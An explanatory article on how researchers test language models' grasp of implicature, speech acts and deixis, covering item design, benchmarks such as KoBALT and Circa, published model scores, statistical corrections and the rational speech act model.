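# Testing pragmatic competence in language models: implicature, speech acts and deixis

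## What is pragmatic competence?

Pragmatic competence is the ability to work out what a speaker means from their words and the context, and to choose one's own words so that others can do the same. Linguists call the study of this ability pragmatics. Its central ideas come from philosophers who lectured in the 1950s and 1960s, and researchers still use them to test the pragmatic competence of language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

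Speaker A, who is holding a picnic, asks speaker B, "Are you coming tomorrow?" B answers, "I have an exam." Most people would take this as a no, although B has not mentioned the picnic. To understand it that way, A has to connect the exam with the picnic and recognize that B is declining an invitation as well as reporting a fact. Anyone who overhears them also has to know who "you" is and which day "tomorrow" is. The wording also suggests the social relationship between A and B. "I'm afraid I have an examination, Professor" would decline the same invitation but suggest a greater social distance.

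### Implicature

The British philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of how a hearer gets from the exam to the refusal. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he distinguished what a speaker says from what the speaker "implicates". B says that B has an exam, which stays close to the conventional meaning of the words. The implicature is that B is not coming to the picnic, which B conveys without saying and leaves A to infer.

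In Grice's explanation, conversation is usually a joint activity with some purpose, however slight. Participants therefore expect each other to follow what he called the cooperative principle, which is to make each contribution "such as is required" by the purpose of the exchange at that point. He sorted the more specific expectations, or maxims, into four groups and gave each group a parallel from outside language.

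- **Quantity:** give as much information as the exchange needs, and no more. Someone mending a car who needs four screws does not want two or six.
- **Quality:** do not say what you believe to be false or have too little evidence for. A cook who needs sugar does not expect salt.
- **Relation:** be relevant. Nobody mixing a cake wants a good book at that moment.
- **Manner:** be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid obscurity and ambiguity. A helper should make plain what he is doing and get on with it.

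A can use these to reason as follows. B has replied to a yes-or-no question with a remark about an exam. The remark seems irrelevant, but nothing suggests that B has stopped cooperating. It becomes relevant if B thinks the exam rules out the picnic. B knows A can see this and has done nothing to stop A from thinking it. So B means that B is not coming.

This argument relies heavily on background knowledge. Exams have fixed times that students cannot easily change. "I have a sandwich" has the same grammar but would puzzle A. B has not said when the exam is, but A assumes it is tomorrow, or soon enough after that B needs to study, because otherwise B would have no reason to mention it. The inference depends on the maxim "be relevant", which is the least developed of the four. Grice admitted that it hides problems he found exceedingly difficult, such as what kinds of relevance there are and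 how they shift during a conversation.

Grice allowed that a hearer may grasp an implicature by intuition, as long as an argument could replace the intuition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Paul Grice* points out that people handle implicatures all the time, mostly without noticing. The maxims show what would justify a hearer's conclusion but don't specify how the hearer reaches it.

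B is turning A down, but still cooperates in Grice's technical sense by giving A a reply that A can use. Grice noted that people can cooperate even when their plans conflict, as when two people mend a car together while each intends to drive off in it and leave the other stranded. Davies (2000) argues that writers on language tend to confuse this technical sense of "cooperative" with the everyday one. Davies also argues that cooperation was peripheral to Grice's thought, which kept returning to rationality and to the difference between what a sentence means and what a speaker means by it.

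On this account B has followed the maxims. Grice found no maxim broken in a very similar case, in which a driver says he is out of petrol and a passer-by tells him there is a garage round the corner, implying that it is open. Other implicatures depend on a speaker breaking a maxim so openly that the hearer is bound to notice, which Grice called flouting. His best-known example is a letter of reference for a philosophy post that praises only the candidate's English and regular attendance. The writer knows the candidate's work and knows that the reader wants to hear about it, so the reader infers that the omission is deliberate and that the candidate is no good at philosophy. B could flout Quality by answering, "Oh, I'd hate to miss my exam." Both know that B does not believe this, so A looks for a related meaning that B could seriously intend, and concludes that B would much rather be at the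 picnic.

Flouting a maxim differs from secretly violating it. If B has no exam and wants the day off, B has violated Quality in a way that A is not meant to notice, which is deception. A speaker may also have to break one maxim to keep another. If A asks when the exam ends and B says, "Some time in the afternoon," B has given less information than A needs to plan the food. If B is still cooperating, B probably does not know the exact time and will not make one up, so the vague answer implicates ignorance.

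The usual way to tell an implicature from part of the literal meaning is to try cancelling it. B can say, "I have an exam, but I'll come afterwards," which removes the implied refusal without contradiction. An entailment, which must be true if the sentence is true, cannot be cancelled. "I have a chemistry exam" entails "I have an exam", so "I have a chemistry exam, but I don't have an exam" contradicts itself. Context can also remove an implicature. If A is a caretaker checking which students will be in the building and asks, "Are you coming tomorrow?", B's reply "I have an exam" means yes.

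Grice listed other properties of implicatures, but Bottyan, who studied whether they can serve as tests, concludes that cancellability is the only practical one of the six. Some cases are awkward even for this test. Suppose A had asked, "Are you doing anything tomorrow?" and B had replied, "I have an exam tomorrow." The reply conveys a yes by being relevant, as an implicature would, but it also entails the yes, so B cannot take it back. Philosophers disagree about whether to call this an implicature. The distinction is clear enough in the picnic example and in most of the examples test writers use.

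B's refusal depends on the particular situation. Other implicatures, which Grice called generalized, normally arise whenever a certain form of words is used, unless something blocks them. The most important type for testing is the scalar implicature, in which a listener infers from a weaker word that a stronger one does not apply. If B says, "I've finished some of my exams," A will infer that B has not finished all of them, because "all" would have been more informative if it were true. B can cancel this implicature too by adding, "In fact, I've finished all of them."

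Test questions about implicature are also hard to write because what a speaker implicates can be indefinite. Grice observed that there may be several ways to reconcile a remark with the cooperative principle, and that the list may be open-ended, which leaves the implicature equally open. B may have to sit the exam during the picnic, need the day for revision, or not want to come and welcome the exam as an excuse. All three amount to a refusal, but they are different messages, and B's reply does not determine which one A should infer.

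Implicature also differs from presupposition, which is what a speaker takes for granted in an utterance. Someone who says "My exam starts at nine" takes for granted that they have an exam. The presupposition remains when the speaker negates the sentence or turns it into a question, as in "My exam doesn't start at nine" and "Does my exam start at nine?"

### Speech acts

B conveys something and also performs an act, namely declining. The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin made such acts a subject of study in lectures he gave at Harvard in 1955. *How to Do Things with Words* (Austin, 1962) begins with utterances such as "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow". Someone who says this in the right circumstances is making a bet, and Austin thought the words were plainly not a true or false report of one. He then argued that speakers also perform acts with ordinary statements and questions.

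Austin distinguished three acts that a speaker can perform with an utterance. The locutionary act is uttering words with a certain sense and reference. In the exchange, B says that B has an exam. The illocutionary act is what the speaker does *in* uttering the words, such as warning, promising or, here, declining. The perlocutionary act is bringing about an effect *by* uttering them. B may disappoint A, or persuade A to move the picnic to Sunday. Austin offered a rough test for telling the last two apart. A speaker can perform an illocutionary act by naming it, as in "I warn you that…", but cannot convince a listener just by saying "I convince you that…".

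Modern writers usually use "speech act" to mean an illocutionary act. The same content can be used to perform different acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Speech Acts* illustrates this with "Is the door shut?", "Shut the door!" and "The door is shut", which express one proposition as a question, a command and an assertion. Grammar marks the difference in these sentences, but often it does not. Austin's example was "It is going to charge", which a hearer can understand word for word and still not know whether the speaker meant it as a warning. Similarly, "I have an exam" is a plain statement when it answers "What's that book for?" and a refusal when it answers an invitation.

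A speech act is indirect when it differs from the act that the sentence's form suggests. The picnic exchange resembles the classic example, discussed in *Indirect speech acts* (1979) by John Searle, the American philosopher who also drew up the most widely used classes of speech act. One friend proposes an evening at the cinema, and the other replies that he has to study for an exam. Searle described ten steps by which the hearer gets from that statement to the refusal. In several steps taken from Grice, the hearer assumes cooperation, finds the literal reply irrelevant, and looks for what else the speaker could mean. Other steps explain why the reply counts as a refusal. Accepting a proposal commits a person to something he must be able to do, so a reason why he can't do it is a reason for turning it down.

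The implied message is distinct from the act, though the two are easy to confuse in this exchange because they occur together. If A asks C whether B is coming, and C says, "B has an exam," C implicates exactly what B did, that B will not be there. But C has not declined the invitation, because it was not C's to refuse. B, by contrast, has declined even if the exam is invented and B's statement is therefore false. Austin similarly held that someone who promises without meaning to keep the promise has still promised, in bad faith.

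### Deixis

Words such as "you" and "tomorrow" refer to different things depending on who is speaking, to whom, where and when. Linguists call this deixis, from the Greek for pointing. Grice treated what words refer to on a given occasion as part of what a speaker *says*, so a hearer who does not know which day "tomorrow" refers to does not yet know the literal meaning.

Person deixis covers words for the people in the conversation, such as "I", "you" and "we". Place deixis covers words for locations relative to those people, such as "here", "there" and "that one". It also includes some verbs. A asks whether B is "coming" because A will be at the picnic, whereas someone who planned to stay home would more naturally ask whether B was "going". Time deixis covers "now", "tomorrow", "last week" and verb tenses.

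Deictic expressions are interpreted relative to a reference point, the deictic centre. By default, this is the speaker at the place and time of speaking, so it shifts when the speaker changes. When A and B talk, A's "you" and B's "I" refer to the same person. On a call between London and New York, each party's "here" is the other's "there". In writing, the times of sending and reading can differ. If A texts "Are you coming tomorrow?" two minutes before midnight and B reads it ten minutes later, "tomorrow" means the day on which B is reading. Speakers can also move the centre elsewhere, as novelists often do. In "She looked at the calendar. The exam was tomorrow," "tomorrow" is the day after the character's present, regardless of the author's or reader's date.

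Anaphora resembles deixis, but an anaphoric word refers back to a phrase already in the text. If B had said, "I have an exam. It starts at nine," then "it" would refer to "an exam". A reader can resolve "it" from the words alone, but can't work out the date of "tomorrow" unless the text also gives the day on which A asked. A word can be both anaphoric and deictic. In "I was born in Leeds and I still live here", "here" refers back to "Leeds" and also places the speaker in Leeds at the time of speaking. Replacing "here" with "there" would place the speaker somewhere else at that time.

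Social deixis marks rank, distance or kinship between people. English does this mostly with titles and forms of address. French speakers have to choose between *tu* and *vous* when addressing one person, and some languages have systems of honorifics, forms that mark respect. "I've got an exam, mate" and "I'm afraid I have an examination, Professor" imply the same thing about the picnic but suggest different relationships between speaker and listener. Grice expected the implicature to survive this kind of rewording. The hearer mostly works from what the speaker said, so a different wording should normally preserve the implicature unless the inference depends on the manner of speaking. The wording doesn't establish the relationship, however, since "Professor" may be a joke between two old friends.

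### Language models

A language model is a program that estimates how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing to predict the next word, or piece of a word, from the preceding text, which produces a base model. If a researcher gives a base model the picnic exchange followed by "B means that", it continues with something probable, which could be the refusal or the next line of a short story. Instruction tuning trains the model further on requests paired with suitable responses, often using people's ratings of its answers as well. This teaches the model to treat "Is B coming to the picnic?" as a question to answer. The text that the model receives is the prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains only the task, while a few-shot prompt begins with some worked examples, such as three other exchanges, each followed by the right interpretation.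 The examples give the model more information to use but don't change the trained model itself. In chain-of-thought prompting, researchers ask a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, and developers have trained many newer models to do this unasked. The model generates that reasoning as it does the rest of its output, and the reasoning may not accurately describe how the model arrived at its answer.

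## How are the test questions built?

A test question, or item, usually consists of a short context, something a person says, a question about those words, and several answer options. One option is the key, which counts as the correct answer, and the others are distractors. A program can score a model by comparing its choice with the key, but the people who wrote the item have already made several judgements about what the speaker meant.

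### Writing an item

To turn the picnic exchange into a test item, a researcher first chooses the phenomenon, here implicature. The researcher then writes a context, such as "A is holding a picnic tomorrow and asks B, 'Are you coming?'", and the target utterance, "I have an exam." The context has to support one reading without revealing it. Without the picnic, the reply implies nothing in particular. If the context adds that A was sorry to hear it, a model could answer correctly without using B's reply.

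B's reply leaves the reason for declining open, so the key should too. "B is not coming to the picnic" is a safe key, but if the key were "B needs the day for revision", people who had understood B would lose marks.

Then the researcher writes the distractors. Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, a test in English and Mandarin Chinese, sort wrong answers into four kinds, which would look like this for the picnic:

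- **Literal:** takes the utterance at face value when the speaker meant something more. "B is telling A about B's timetable."
- **Wrong but non-literal:** draws an inference, but not the right one. "B wants A to help with revision."
- **Merely associated:** shares words or a topic with the story but does not explain why B spoke. "The exam will have a question about picnics."
- **Unrelated:** has no meaningful connection with what B was trying to convey. "B has lost an umbrella."

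These labels show how a model went wrong. Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022), in *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*, argued that earlier tests had mostly sorted answers into pragmatic and non-pragmatic, which revealed little about a model's weaknesses. A model that picks the timetable has missed that B was implying something, while one that picks the revision has inferred the wrong message.

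The answer options can be very close, as in one item from the set that Hu and colleagues used. In a coffee shop, Leslie asks Jane about the man she was with last night, and Jane replies, "The latte is unbelievable here." The correct answer is that Jane does not want to discuss the topic. The literal distractor is that she thinks the latte is the best in town, and the associated distractor is that the man makes unbelievable lattes. The incorrect non-literal option is that a coffee break is not a good time to discuss men. This partly overlaps with the correct answer, because if Jane thought that, she would also not want to discuss the topic. The literal option may be true as well, since Jane may love the latte. The item more or less works because the question is why Jane replied as she did, and the correct answer is the best explanation among the options.

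Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their answer keys are correct only relative to a norm, because people vary widely in how they use non-literal language. This is one reason to try the items on native speakers before giving them to a model. Checkers can catch unnatural wording or a second defensible answer, but those who work with the test writers and know what an item is meant to test are likely to see the intended answer more easily than a stranger would.

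The last step is to collect a human baseline by giving the same items to a specified group of people. Cao and colleagues asked ten native speakers of each language, all from the University of Cambridge, to answer 60 items taken from television dialogue. They use the results only descriptively, because ten people are too few for statistical comparisons. A baseline also depends on the conditions under which people took the test. Hu and colleagues gave models almost the same instructions that people had received in an earlier experiment, but left out the request to answer as quickly as possible. A model that outscores hurried people on these items might not outscore people who had more time.

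### Where the material comes from

*Pragmatics in the Era of Large Language Models* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveys 57 papers on resources for testing pragmatics and describes two ways to build a dataset. Researchers can collect language and then label the pragmatic phenomena in it, or start from a linguistic theory and create sentences that fit it.

Experts who write items from scratch control what each one tests. Hu and colleagues used items that such experts had written, with 20 to 40 for each of seven phenomena. The drawbacks are that the sets are small and the stories are tidy. A two- or three-sentence story written to test irony gives a reader little else to attend to, whereas people in real conversations have to notice the irony first.

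Crowdsourcing, in which many people recruited online write or label material, produces more data and can show where ordinary speakers disagree, but it gives the researcher less control over quality. Ma and colleagues found that few projects collect language directly from people, because participants are hard to recruit. Some of these projects use games, such as reference games, in which one player describes an object from a set and another has to pick it out. The object the first player was describing is the correct answer, so no expert has to decide what the description meant.

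Scripts offer longer exchanges between characters with a history. Cao and colleagues took 60 English dialogue items from the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory* and 60 Chinese ones from *My Own Swordsman*. They condensed the scenes into short scenarios and replaced the characters' names so that models would be less likely to recognize the source, but otherwise kept the wording of the dialogue. For jokes, the correct answer is the original punchline. For everything else, the researchers wrote both the correct answers and the distractors. Sitcom dialogue isn't ordinary conversation either, because its writers have to make sure an audience gets the point.

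Most of the datasets in the survey by Ma and colleagues build on older datasets. This saves work, but it carries over any faults and makes the tests less independent than they look. Of the 943 items per language in the test by Cao and colleagues, 883 come from two earlier English collections, one of which also supplied the items for the test by Hu and colleagues. A model's good results on both tests are therefore partly the same evidence counted twice.

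When researchers start from theory, they can often produce labels automatically. Ma and colleagues describe a Turkish dataset whose makers listed pairs such as "some" and "all" and had GPT-4 write sentences around them. Another team searched for English sentences in which a writer had spelled out a scalar implicature with "but not", as in "The soup was warm but not hot", and split each into two parts, the first of which implies the second. Automatic labeling scales well, but the labels are based on what the theory predicts, and readers of a particular sentence may not draw the inference.

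Language models now also help write the tests. Ma and colleagues report one project in which GPT-3.5 sped up the work but was unreliable when asked to generate implicatures directly. Cao and colleagues used models to adapt English items into Chinese. Three models each produced a version of every purpose-written item, annotators rated the versions, and people revised the best one. The researchers dropped five jokes whose puns did not work in Chinese. None of the three models was tested, but a later model from one of the same families, Google's Gemini, was.

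Such adaptation is needed because English dominates the field. Only 11 of the 57 papers that Ma and colleagues surveyed cover another language. A literal translation can turn a test of inference into a test of whether the reader knows a foreign idiom.

### Asking for a meaning or for a category

Some questions are about what a speaker meant, such as "What is B telling A?" after the picnic exchange. Others require a linguistic category as the answer, such as "Which type of speech act does B perform?" or "Which of Grice's maxims does B appear to break?"

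Most adults could answer the first question without having heard of Grice. The other two also require knowing the terminology, so a person who understood B at once might get them wrong. Conversely, a model trained on linguistics textbooks may match a typical example to its label but be unable to interpret a less typical remark in a conversation.

Tests of the same phenomenon can differ in this way. In the latte item, Jane flouts the maxim of relation, but Hu and colleagues ask only why she replied as she did. Other researchers might use the same exchange but ask for the name of the maxim. Both groups could report the result as a score for "conversational maxims".

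In natural language inference, another common format, the model has to decide whether one text follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. By logic alone, "Not all of the students passed" neither follows from "Some of the students passed" nor contradicts it, since "some" is true even if all of them passed. But a test of scalar implicature may count "follows" as the correct answer. A model can make the expected inference and still be marked wrong if it applies the logical definition, so the instructions have to specify which definition to use.

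### A worked example: KoBALT

*KoBALT* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a Korean test that mixes both sorts of question. It has 700 items with ten answer options each, covering five areas of linguistics. Seven linguistically trained annotators wrote the questions from scratch, partly so that models would be unlikely to have been trained on them. Several of the annotators checked each question for grammar, naturalness, clarity and fit with the phenomenon it tests.

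Seoul National University's *KoBALT-700*, the project's web page, lists 81 pragmatics items: 22 on speech acts, 22 on implicature, 17 on conversational principles, 17 on deixis and reference, and 3 on social relationships. For the other areas, the team drew largely on school curricula and language examinations. Those rarely cover pragmatics, so for these items the team used categories from academic research. Some implicature items ask for the implied meaning, while others give the intended meaning and ask which utterance would convey it. Speech-act items may ask for the type of act or for two utterances that perform the same type.

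The team tested models from 2024 and 2025. Each model had to reason step by step and finish with a fixed sentence naming its choice. These are the accuracies of four of them, where 1.00 means that every answer was correct:

| Category | Items | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicature | 22 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Speech acts | 22 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
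| Conversational principles | 17 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Deixis and reference | 17 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Social relationships | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| All pragmatics | 81 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.37 |

Shin and colleagues' sample implicature question presents ten exchanges, each with a yes-or-no question and an indirect reply, and asks which reply does *not* reveal whether the answer is yes or no. In one wrong option, someone who is asked whether they like films replies that they prefer more active hobbies, which implies no. In the correct option, a parent who is asked whether their daughter does well at school replies that she takes after her mother in brains ("not mine" in the published translation).

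The answer key is reasonable, because the reply doesn't answer the question for a listener who doesn't know how clever the mother is. Many listeners would still hear a modest yes, with the father joking at his own expense. Others might hear him blaming his wife. In a real conversation, his tone of voice would probably show which he meant, but the item doesn't indicate tone.

The question also asks the model to classify exchanges. The model has to recognize that the reply about hobbies gives an answer, but it never has to say that the answer is no. It has to classify ten exchanges for one mark. If a model judged each exchange correctly 95% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all ten right only about 60% of the time. It might still choose the correct option by comparing the doubtful cases, but a wrong answer doesn't show whether it misread one exchange or most of them.

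The 18 models with published category scores averaged about 6% on deixis and reference, below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten options, and nine of them got nothing right. Shin and colleagues suggest that terms of address and reference specific to Korean may be the cause. Effective distractors, a few disputable answer keys, or answers in the wrong format, which count as errors, could also push scores below chance. Korean speakers' accuracy on the same items would help to separate these explanations, but the team did not report it.

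After testing, Shin and colleagues sorted the questions by difficulty, using the answers of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. They labelled the 182 questions that all four models answered correctly "easy", the 220 that two or three answered correctly "intermediate", and the 298 that one or none answered correctly "hard". These four models score 100% on the easy questions by definition. The levels don't measure how hard people find the questions, which they list among the test's limitations.

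They expected the levels to stay useful for future models, but newer models already answer many of the hard questions correctly. In the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), published in August, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4 Flash scores 75.3% on the whole test, against 61% for the best model in the original study. It must have answered at least 125 of the hard questions correctly, even if it got every easy and intermediate question right. Reasoning effort also affects scores. In the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scores 45.0% at medium effort and 52.6% at high. Neither report gives separate results for pragmatics, which makes up less than 12% of the questions, so the rise in the total could have come mostly from grammar.

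Shin and colleagues also checked the test against human preferences. They chose 99 questions from all five areas, reworded them to sound like a user's queries, and collected answers from four models. Ninety-five people, 54 of them linguistics students, compared the answers in pairs and cast 51,528 votes. The team used the votes to calculate a strength for each model, where model *i*'s expected share of votes against model *j* is *i*'s strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with 1.650 and GPT-4o second with 1.018, so Claude should win about 62% of the votes between them. Qwen2.5-72B came third and Llama 3.3 70B fourth. The four models ranked in the same order on the test itself. Across the 24 phenomena in KoBALT, the correlation between a model's accuracy and its strength was between 0.57 and 0.64.

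The team takes the correlation between accuracy and preference as validation, but the raters could see the correct answer while they voted. When only one of two models had it right, that model won 82% to 92% of the time, depending on the model. The correlation is therefore hardly surprising. It shows that people like correct answers to questions about Korean, but not whether the questions measure pragmatic competence.

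### How much a score can tell

Two simple calculations help in reading such results. The first corrects for guessing. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *s* of the questions and guesses blindly among *k* options on the rest. Its accuracy will be *s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*. Solving for *s* gives

corrected score = (accuracy − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

After correction for chance, a score of 0 means chance level and 1 means a perfect score. The correction matters most when questions in the same test have different numbers of options. On Cao and colleagues' English items, Llama 3.3 70B scored 81% on judging whether two sentences form a coherent story, which has two options, and 78% on metaphor, which has five. The corrected scores are 0.62 for coherence and 0.73 for metaphor, so the model did better on metaphor relative to chance. Cao and colleagues left the coherence items out of their statistical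 comparison of phenomena for this reason.

With KoBALT's ten options, the correction for guessing is small, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 0.64 on pragmatics becomes 0.60. But the formula assumes that a model which doesn't know the answer is equally likely to pick any option. If two of four options are so implausible that any model can rule them out, a model that guesses is choosing between two, and the formula corrects too little. An accuracy of 70% would then correspond to a corrected score of 0.40, rather than the 0.60 that the formula gives for four options.

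The second calculation deals with small numbers of questions. A model's accuracy on 17 items is only an estimate of how it would do on a large supply of similar ones. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for that underlying accuracy. The simplest method fails at the extremes, since for three correct answers out of three it gives an interval of zero width, as if three questions had settled the matter. Wilson's method avoids this. For an observed accuracy *p* on *n* items, with *z* = 1.96, the limits are

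[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet on KoBALT, the published accuracies and item counts lead to these results:

| Category | Correct answers | Accuracy | Corrected for guessing | 95% interval for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicature | 17 of 22 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.57 to 0.90 |
| Speech acts | 14 of 22 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.43 to 0.80 |
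| Conversational principles | 12 of 17 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.47 to 0.87 |
| Deixis and reference | 6 of 17 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.17 to 0.59 |
| Social relationships | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.44 to 1.00 |
| All pragmatics | 52 of 81 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.53 to 0.74 |

A model that would get more than half of all social relationship questions wrong could still have got a perfect score on the ones in this test. The gap between implicature and speech acts is only three answers and could easily be luck. The gap between implicature and deixis is better evidence of a real difference. If the two sets of questions were equally hard for the model, a gap at least that large would occur in only about one in a hundred tests.

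Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because they are calculated as if the items were a random sample of all possible questions on a topic such as Korean deixis. A small team wrote the items and may have favoured certain constructions. More items would reduce the part of the uncertainty due to chance. Measuring an accuracy of around 0.65 to within five percentage points either way would take about 350 questions per category, more than four times as many as KoBALT has for all of pragmatics.

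## Can models recover what a speaker implies?

Researchers have mostly tested this with exchanges like the one about the picnic, in which the reply to a yes-or-no question contains neither "yes" nor "no". Such replies are common. Louis, Roth and Radlinski (2020), in *I'd rather just go to bed*, extracted 6,327 yes-or-no questions from film dialogue and found that only 53% got a direct answer such as "yes", "no" or "maybe".

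### Indirect answers

Louis and colleagues built Circa, a dataset of 34,268 English questions and indirect answers. They wrote ten everyday situations, such as two colleagues leaving work on a Friday, and asked online workers for questions that might come up. Other workers answered the questions without using "yes" or "no". Nobody told them which meaning to convey, so some of their answers were hedged or unclear, as answers often are in conversation.

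Five more people then read each pair and chose how the questioner would interpret the answer. The key is the label that at least three of them chose:

| Label | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Yes | 42.3% |
| No | 31.6% |
| Yes, subject to some conditions | 7.5% |
| Probably yes, or sometimes yes | 3.6% |
| Probably no | 3.4% |
| In the middle | 1.9% |
| Other | 1.5% |
| Not sure how the questioner would interpret it | 0.2% |
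| No majority | 8.0% |

All five people agreed on 49% of the pairs. When the researchers merged "probably yes" with "yes", "probably no" with "no", and "not sure" with "in the middle", full agreement rose to 71%. People often agreed on the direction of an answer but not on how definite it was.

The researchers trained BERT, a Google language model from 2018, on part of the dataset and tested it on the rest. With the merged labels, it was right 88% of the time. A version that saw only the answers still reached 82%, because "I would love to" means yes after almost any question. The question matters for a reply like "I really dislike bananas", which means yes if the speaker was asked whether there is anything they won't eat. BERT was weakest on the less definite labels. Asked whether they had ever bought a romance novel, one person replied, "I prefer to read horror books." The correct label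 was "probably no", but BERT labeled it "no", as it did for 69% of the "probably no" answers.

BERT had learned from almost 20,000 labelled examples. In *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022) tested what models could do without such training. They took 600 exchanges from a collection published by Elizabeth George and Radhika Mamidi in 2020, keeping only those that imply a plain yes or no. In one example, Esther invites Juan to a party on Friday and he replies, "I have to work." The prompt reports the exchange and ends with either "which means yes" or "which means no". A model is right if it gives the correct ending a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had to write the answer instead, because their probabilities were not available. The researchers used six wordings of the prompt and averaged the results.

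They compared base models with models trained further on dialogue, on standard language tasks with one instruction per dataset, or on data with a separate instruction for each example. The table shows some of their results without worked examples in the prompt, followed by results for newer models on the same data. *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested the newer base models, and *PRAGREST* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the newer instruction-tuned ones.

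| Model | Training after the base stage | Tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot-2.7B | Dialogue | 2022–23 | 53.4% |
| GPT-3-175B | None | 2022–23 | 57.7% |
| Flan-T5-11B | One instruction per dataset | 2022–23 | 60.8% |
| text-davinci-001 | One instruction per example | 2022–23 | 72.3% |
| GPT-4 | One instruction per example | 2022–23 | 81.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 2025 | 69.5% |
| OLMo-2-32B | None | 2025 | 75.5% |
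| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | Instruction tuning | 2026 | 74.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Instruction tuning | 2026 | 80.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Instruction tuning | 2026 | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | Instruction tuning | 2026 | 82.7% |
| People, on average | | 2022–23 | 86.2% |

The human figure comes from twenty people, five for each exchange. Some of their "errors" turned out to be ambiguous exchanges or mistakes in the answer key, so the figure isn't a ceiling on understanding. The table shows that models which fit on a single computer now match GPT-4's original score. Its 2026 models are all small, so it doesn't show what the strongest current models can do.

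Ruis and colleagues concluded that training with an instruction for every example made the difference. OpenAI had not published how it trained its models, so the best evidence is a pair of Cohere models that differed only in this training. Without worked examples in the prompt, the two scored almost the same, 58.5% for the base model and 60.2% for the tuned one. With five worked examples, the base model scored 65.1% and the tuned one 75.4%.

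A single worked example raised the tuned Cohere model's accuracy to 72.8%, but the model is unlikely to have learned about implicature from one exchange. When Ruis and colleagues put random answers in the worked examples, accuracy did not fall, so the examples mostly showed the model that it should answer yes or no. Some of the errors it made without examples therefore came from misunderstanding the task rather than from missing the implicature.

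Chain-of-thought prompting raised some models' scores and lowered others'. GPT-4's score rose from 82.0% to 86.5%, about the human average, while text-davinci-001's fell from 74.5% to 67.3%. GPT-4 had repeatedly misinterpreted an exchange in which someone asks whether there is a bus to the station and is told, "You can't rely on it." When it wrote out its reasoning, it usually concluded that there is a bus but that it is unreliable.

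### From "some" to "not all"

In these exchanges, the hearer needs to know about work, parties and buses. A scalar implicature depends much more on the choice of one word. When B tells A, "I've finished some of my exams," A can reach "not all" in five steps:

1. B's sentence is literally true if B has finished at least one exam, even if B has finished every one.
2. B could have said "all" instead of "some", which would have been just as short and more informative.
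3. A expects B to give as much relevant information as B truthfully can.
4. So B was not in a position to say "all".
5. B knows how many exams B has finished, so B has not finished all of them.

The last step fails if the speaker may not know. If C has seen B leave two exams and says, "B has finished some of them," A can conclude only that C isn't sure about the rest. The third step also depends on what A wants to know. If A had asked only whether B's exams had started, "some" would have been informative enough, and B might not have bothered to say "all".

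The rational speech act model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, turns this argument into a calculation. It describes a listener who reasons about a speaker, who reasons about a simpler, literal listener. Suppose B has finished either all of the exams or just some of them, A considers these equally likely, and B can say only "some" or "all".

The literal listener rules out whatever the sentence makes false. "All" leaves one possibility. "Some" leaves both, at 0.5 each. The speaker then chooses each word in proportion to how strongly it would make the literal listener believe the truth:

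| What is true | Literal listener's belief in it after "some" | After "all" | Speaker says "some" | Speaker says "all" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not all finished | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| All finished | 0.5 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

In the bottom row, 0.5 and 1 add up to 1.5, so the speaker says "some" with a probability of 0.5/1.5, or 1/3. A speaker who has finished everything might therefore still say "some", but is less likely to. A hears "some" and applies Bayes' rule, which weights each possibility by how likely it made the word:

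P(not all | "some") = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/3) = 0.75

Hearing "some" raises A's belief in "not all" from 0.5 to 0.75. A still gives "all" a probability of 0.25, so B can cancel the implicature.

The strength of the inference depends on the assumptions. If both listeners start out 90% sure that B has finished everything, "some" raises the probability of "not all" only from 0.10 to 0.19. The inference is stronger if the speaker more strongly prefers the informative word. For listeners who start out 50% sure, the probability of "not all" after "some" rises from 0.75 to 0.94 if the speaker raises the literal listener's beliefs to the fourth power before comparing them.

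The set of alternatives matters even more. If B could also have said "only some", speakers who had finished and speakers who hadn't would each say "some" a third of the time, so A couldn't tell from "some" whether B had finished. Linguists call this the symmetry problem. One common solution is to penalize longer phrases, so that speakers tend to avoid "only some". But the modeller still has to decide which alternatives the listener considers.

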